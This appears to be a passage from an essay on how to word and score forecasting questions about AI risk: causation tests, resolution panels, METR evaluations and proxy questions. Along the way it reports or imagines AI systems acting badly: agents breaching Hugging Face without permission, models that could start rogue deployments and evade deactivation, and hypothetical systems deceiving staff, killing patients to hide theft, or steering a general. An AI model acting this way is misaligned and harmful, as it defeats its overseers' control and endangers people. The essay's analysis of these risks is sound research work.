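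Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which an action caused the deaths if they wouldn't have happened without it. If the grid would have held with the device on, the AI system caused the deaths. But the deaths also wouldn't have happened if the engineer had acted or the storm had missed, so the test gives three causes. Separate reports on AI accidents, human error and extreme weather could each count the same 600 people, and anyone who added their totals would get 1,800.

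Asking for the "main" cause would produce a single answer, but even a clairvoyant who knew everything about the blackout would have to ask how to rank the three causes. An insurer might pick the storm, while a trade union might blame the company for leaving one tired engineer on duty.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a version of the but-for test in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. Under their definition, AI causes an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel, chosen beforehand, believe that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI after 2022. They applied the same rule to a question about smaller disasters and added examples while the study was running. AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them. A terrorist using AI to build a much more dangerous weapon than they could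 otherwise have built would count.

A panel lets people settle the question, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's verdict as well as what happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% probability that AI really causes such a disaster, and a 70% probability that, if it does, more than four-fifths of the panel will agree that it did. The forecaster's answer to the question would be 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, plus a little for the chance that the panel wrongly blames AI.

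The rule covers harm from AI in general, including the terrorist example, where the AI system did what it was told and nobody lost control of it. For a question about loss of control, the judges can imagine that the same AI system had done only what its operator authorised, instead of imagining a world without recent AI. In the power company's case, the device would have stayed on. The choice of comparison can reverse the answer, because without any AI the company might have used older software that would have let the grid fail in an ordinary storm.

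Chance complicates matters further, because nobody can rerun the storm. Say engineers estimate that in storms like this one the grid fails 10% of the time with the device on and 60% of the time with it off. If switching the device off never prevents a failure, the probability that it made the difference on this occasion is

(60% − 10%) / 60% ≈ 83%

A clairvoyant who knew the strength of every gust and cable could replace the 83% with a yes or a no. Human judges can't, so the question has to state how sure they must be. The blackout counts if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if it is "at least 90% sure". "More likely than not" is the better default for a forecast, because the events judges wrongly count and the ones they wrongly leave out partly cancel. A court deciding whether to punish someone has good reason to require more certainty.

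A drafter also has to decide how much of the harm to count. Suppose the floods from the storm killed 900 people, the blackout killed 600, and the threshold is 1,000 deaths. Under the institute's rule the event counts, because without the AI system the total would have been below the threshold. Now suppose the floods killed 1,100 people and the blackout killed 900. The AI system did more harm, but the event no longer counts, because the storm would have passed the threshold by itself. Counting only the deaths the AI system added avoids this problem. Neither blackout would then reach 1,000, and a drafter who thinks 600 deaths are bad enough can lower the threshold.

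A forecasting question about AI risk can be tied to a court ruling, but courts usually decide a different question. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without permission. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. At a Senate hearing the next day, Josh Hawley suggested a rule for developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." That may be a good rule for liability, since it holds the developer liable however many other people made mistakes. But the court could find that OpenAI broke no law even if everyone agreed about what its agents had done. A forecaster predicting the ruling is therefore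 mostly predicting how a judge will read the statute.

### Three questions about 2035

The rules so far can turn "Will we lose control of AI by 2035?" into three questions of increasing severity. In all three, the event must begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, anywhere in the world, under the laws then in force. The operator is the person or organisation that set the system running. An action is authorised if the operator ordered it or would have approved it beforehand. Seven judges, named in advance with substitutes in several countries, decide by majority vote no later than the end of 2037. Each judge votes yes only if they think yes is more likely than not.

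**The runaway question.** "Will an AI system keep running on computers outside its operator's control for at least seven days after the operator first tries to stop it? The answer is no if someone the system has not deceived is deliberately keeping it running."

Suppose an engineer grows fond of a system that the company wants to retire, and copies it to rented servers, where it runs for a month. The answer is no unless the system deceived the engineer, for example by lying about the company's plans. People who fear persuasive AI would object to a no if the system had won the engineer over without any false statement. The drafter could replace "deceived" with "influenced", but any system influences the people who talk to it. The answer would then be yes even for an ordinary thief who had chatted with the system before stealing it.

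The damage question could be rewritten as "Will an AI system, by doing something unauthorised, cause at least 1,000 additional deaths or $10 billion of additional damage within 30 days? 'Additional' means beyond what would have happened if the system had done only what its operator authorised. 'Damage' means the cost of repairs and lost output in 2026 dollars, and excludes falls in share prices."

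If criminals tell a stolen system to shut down hospitals and 2,000 patients die, the answer is no, because the criminals are the operator and authorised it. If they told it only to steal money, and it shut down the hospitals to cover its tracks, the answer is yes, although the criminals are also to blame. A harder case is two banks' trading systems that each follow their instructions but set each other off and freeze payments across Europe for a week. Nobody wanted or authorised the result, but neither system did anything that its own operator would have forbidden. The answer under this wording is no, but a finance ministry would probably want to count such a case, so it should ask for a separate probability of accidents between systems that follow their instructions.

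The takeover question can be rewritten as "Will AI systems stop the government of a country with at least 10 million people from controlling its electricity grid, payment system or armed forces for 365 days in a row?" A government controls a service if the people or machines that run it normally carry out its orders. The answer is no if the AI systems would stop when some person or organisation told them to.

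Suppose a general seizes power with the help of AI systems that run the army's drones. If the drones would stand down on the general's order, this is a human coup and the answer is no. But suppose the systems also choose everything the general reads, so that the general never wants to give that order. Under the question's wording, the answer is still clearly no, but that leaves open whether the general or the systems are in charge.

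### How far the answers are from the worry

Suppose an assessor has a definite worry in mind: that something which starts by 2035 will leave humanity permanently under the power of AI systems. She can't define "under the power of", but she knows roughly what she means, and puts it at 4%. These are her other probabilities:

| Question | Probability of yes | Probability of the worry if yes | Probability of the worry if no |
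|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 60% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Damage | 12% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Takeover | 2% | 60% | 2.9% |

Each row averages to 4%. For the damage question, for example, 0.12 × 15% + 0.88 × 2.5% = 4%.

A journalist could truthfully report that she sees a 60% chance of AI escaping human control by 2035. That is 15 times the 4% she gives to the outcome she fears, because she expects most runaway systems to be a nuisance that engineers clean up within a month. Her probability for the takeover question is 2%, only half of that 4%. She thinks people would reverse 40% of such takeovers, so the rest contribute only 1.2 percentage points (0.6 × 2%). The other 2.8 points (0.98 × 2.9%) come from futures in which the answer to the takeover question is no. In some of these, people have willingly handed everything over, and in others the systems do nothing conspicuous until 2040 or nobody has noticed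 them yet.

The answer to the runaway question is also no if a system runs away and nobody notices, because its operator never tries to stop it. The drafter could add "or would have tried, if the operator had known". A clairvoyant could settle that version, and EFSA's rule would allow it, but the judges could settle it only if somebody discovered the system by 2037.

### An epidemic question that puts AI in the conditions

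For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI systems could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% if AI had that ability but the models had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. The superforecasters also expected AI to raise the risk, but by less.

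The definition of the event doesn't mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused a particular epidemic. AI appears only in the conditions, and its effect is the difference between the probabilities under those conditions. On the median expert's numbers, (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80% of the risk in the world with capable AI comes from the change in conditions. The same approach would work for the power company, by comparing the yearly risk of a deadly blackout with and without AI in charge of maintenance.

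Rosenberg and colleagues point out a weakness of this approach in their own conditional questions. Forecasters can take "if this happens" to mean "if this changes and all else stays the same", or they can treat it as news about what kind of world they are in. A world with AI that good at virology probably has better AI everywhere, including in vaccine development, and perhaps more nervous governments. If the experts took this into account, the 1.2 percentage points do not measure the effect of the virology skill alone. "Human-caused" can also be hard to settle, as the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows.

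The condition was clear enough to check. Most experts had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025, so the 1.5% had become a forecast about the actual world, leaving aside any safeguards in place.

Checking the 1.5% will take much longer. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86% if the annual rate is 1.5% and 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97% if it is 0.3%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible would still give the higher one a 47% probability after ten years without one of these epidemics.

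### The METR question

Participants in the institute's 2023 study also forecast something close to the runaway question. They estimated how likely it was that METR, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

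The evaluators have to see these abilities in real conditions or close simulations, and they judge effectiveness by their own standards. If several projects disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe. The median skeptic gave a 1% probability to a yes, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. When the organisers had earlier asked an almost identical question and allowed about ten minutes instead of an hour, the concerned group's median was 40%.

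The question was still open in early December 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the evidence included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

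This isn't enough for a yes, because "plausibly" is not a finding that models can do it, and a deployment that people can easily shut down doesn't meet the deactivation condition. But METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The skeptics' estimate of 1% already looks too low.

Because the event is a published conclusion, almost anybody could settle the question by reading METR's website, but the answer could be no even if models have all three abilities, for instance if METR ran out of money or the companies stopped cooperating. In the 2026 exercise, each company could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could redact its own non-public information. METR also admits that it sometimes "refrained from making an unflattering claim" when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.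 METR stands by its conclusions, and an outside evaluator with this much access is better than a company evaluating itself. Still, a forecaster has to account for METR's dependence on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

### Precise questions that miss the point

The main objection to this rewriting is that the precise question may not be worth answering. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments and a co-author of the institute's 2023 study, has written about this trade-off between rigour and relevance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner concede that the questions people really care about often cannot be scored, and that those that can may matter little on their own.

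One question in the 2023 study was whether an AI system would be responsible, by 2030, for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median skeptic gave this 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the answer already appears to be yes, pending a ruling by the study's panel. This is among the most impressive things AI has done. Yet the median skeptic had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no, and the median concerned participant would have been slightly less worried after a yes.

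Tetlock and Gardner reply that we can ask many small questions that bear on the big one. Nobody can score forecasts for "Are we heading for a war in Korea?" with any precision, but people can score forecasts of whether North Korea will test another nuclear weapon, reject talks or fire artillery at the South. These are proxy questions, which people can settle and use in place of one they can't.

Somebody then has to choose the proxies. Rosenberg and colleagues scored theirs by how much the answer would be expected to change a person's mind, which they call the value of information. If q is the person's current probability of the worry, p₁ their probability after a yes and p₀ their probability after a no, the value is

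P(yes) × D(p₁) + P(no) × D(p₀)

where D(p) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is zero if the answer changes nothing and grows as p moves away from q. Dividing by the value of being told outright whether the worry comes true gives a percentage.

For the assessor who assigns her worry a 4% probability, the runaway question scores about 1%, the damage question 9% and the takeover question 16%. The runaway question scores lowest, although she is least sure of its answer, because neither answer would move her far from 4%. The takeover question scores highest, although she is 98% sure the answer is no, because a yes would raise her probability fifteenfold.

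Real questions score lower than these invented ones. Among those due to resolve by 2030, the best for the median concerned participant scored 2.4%, and the best for the median skeptic scored 1.2%. Both were about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. When the organisers picked the best question for each individual, the median scores were 5% for the concerned group and 10% for the skeptics.

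The institute also measured how far each answer would bring the two groups together, and the METR question did best. To see how, take the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking. One was a skeptic with a 0.2% probability of an AI catastrophe and the other a concerned participant with 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. After a yes they would be at 0.22% and 30.5%, and after a no at 0.196% and 19.4%. The researchers combined the pair's own forecasts into a 22.2% probability of a yes. The expected gap is therefore

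0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

which is one point smaller than before. The researchers' own measure, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at about 5%.

A yes would widen this pair's gap in percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic would barely change. The gap is likely to shrink only because a no is more probable and would reassure the concerned participant a little. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the best short-term question was expected to close about one point of a gap of about 25.

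### Would more questions help?

If each of ten questions closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of it. The true figure is probably lower because the answers are correlated. For example, if METR finds that models can evade deactivation, somebody has probably also found AI systems that seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once, so nobody knows how much of the gap their 37 questions would close together.

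However well a question is drafted, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect it to persuade them much. If they saw more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, their estimate would already have to be above 0.1%. In general, people who expected a question to bring their estimates together would already be closer together.

Even with a precise question, people may imagine different versions of a yes. Given the phrase "an AI system evades deactivation", a participant who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that defeats a government, while a skeptic may picture one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. The two could then seem to disagree about what a yes means, although they would react the same way to the same event. One skeptic objected that the abilities in the METR question might exist in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Adding a threshold to the question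 helps, and so does asking people to describe the yes they have in mind.

The scores are not very reliable. One of the study's questions was about two AI disasters of increasing size. Concerned participants who spent ten minutes on it gave a median probability of existential catastrophe of 37% if the answer turned out to be yes. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than their starting point. The researchers also found that, with so few participants, many of the rankings could easily be due to chance.

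A linked set of questions is a better guide than a single probability for a loosely defined risk, because it shows which events would change someone's mind. But it does little to settle disagreements, and its developers have acknowledged this more frankly than its critics have.

### When a clear measure stops working

A drafter can also make a question clear by tying it to an official test, as EFSA does when it defines a property by the procedure for establishing it. But the test may stop measuring the property even though the question is still clear.

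SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source software. A computer tests the model's solution to each one. Suppose someone had asked in 2024, "Will an AI system score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2027?" A clairvoyant could answer immediately. But according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so no simple correction would work. Forecasters could still settle the question in 2027, but they would learn rather little about whether AI can write software.

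A test can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR estimates AI agents' abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A forecaster predicting METR's measurement for 2030 must therefore guess what METR will be measuring by then.

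Drafters can plan for this by adding a rule for what happens if the test's own makers abandon it, such as letting the judges name a successor. They can also state the purpose beside the question ("this is meant to show whether AI can do a programmer's job"), so that later readers can tell whether the question still serves it. Questions with short deadlines are less likely to have these problems. The METR question runs until 2030, but it can still be resolved if the tests change, because it lets the evaluators apply their own standards. However, "effective" may then mean something stricter or looser in 2030 than it did in 2023.

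### Scoring forecasts that nobody can settle

Human extinction passes the clairvoyance test almost perfectly, but nobody will ever score a forecast of it properly. Forecasters usually lose points equal to the square of their error, so somebody who said 3% loses 0.03² if the event doesn't happen and 0.97² if it does. Under that rule, a person who believes 3% minimizes their expected loss by saying 3%. But if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. A person who cared only about their score would therefore say 0% whatever they believed.

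A bet on the end of the world can partly work if the person predicting it is paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% probability of doom. Such bets show that somebody is serious, but a person who badly needs cash might accept the same terms without expecting any catastrophe.

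For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers of the institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and earned points for accurately predicting those of the other experts and superforecasters. In an earlier experiment on questions with known answers, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues found that people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the truth. The method gives participants a reason to work hard and to understand other people's arguments.

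Scoring people on how well they predict the group's answers can't show that the group is right. If everybody says 0.4% and the true risk is 5%, the person who predicts 0.4% gets full marks. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that high scorers tended to give lower probabilities of extinction, and that superforecasters scored better than experts. But the superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well.

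Forecasts on near-term proxies can be checked against what actually happens, which reciprocal scoring doesn't allow. If someone expects extinction to happen through AI systems evading deactivation, then an unstoppable attack, and then the death of everybody on remote islands, the METR question can test the first step. It gives no information about the last, and many of the skeptics doubted the later steps most. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be mostly right.

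People may be tempted to treat what can be scored as a substitute for what can't. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among all the experts and 0.24% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers. An official who used only the high scorers' estimates would cut the figure more than twelvefold on the basis of five people's skill at that task.
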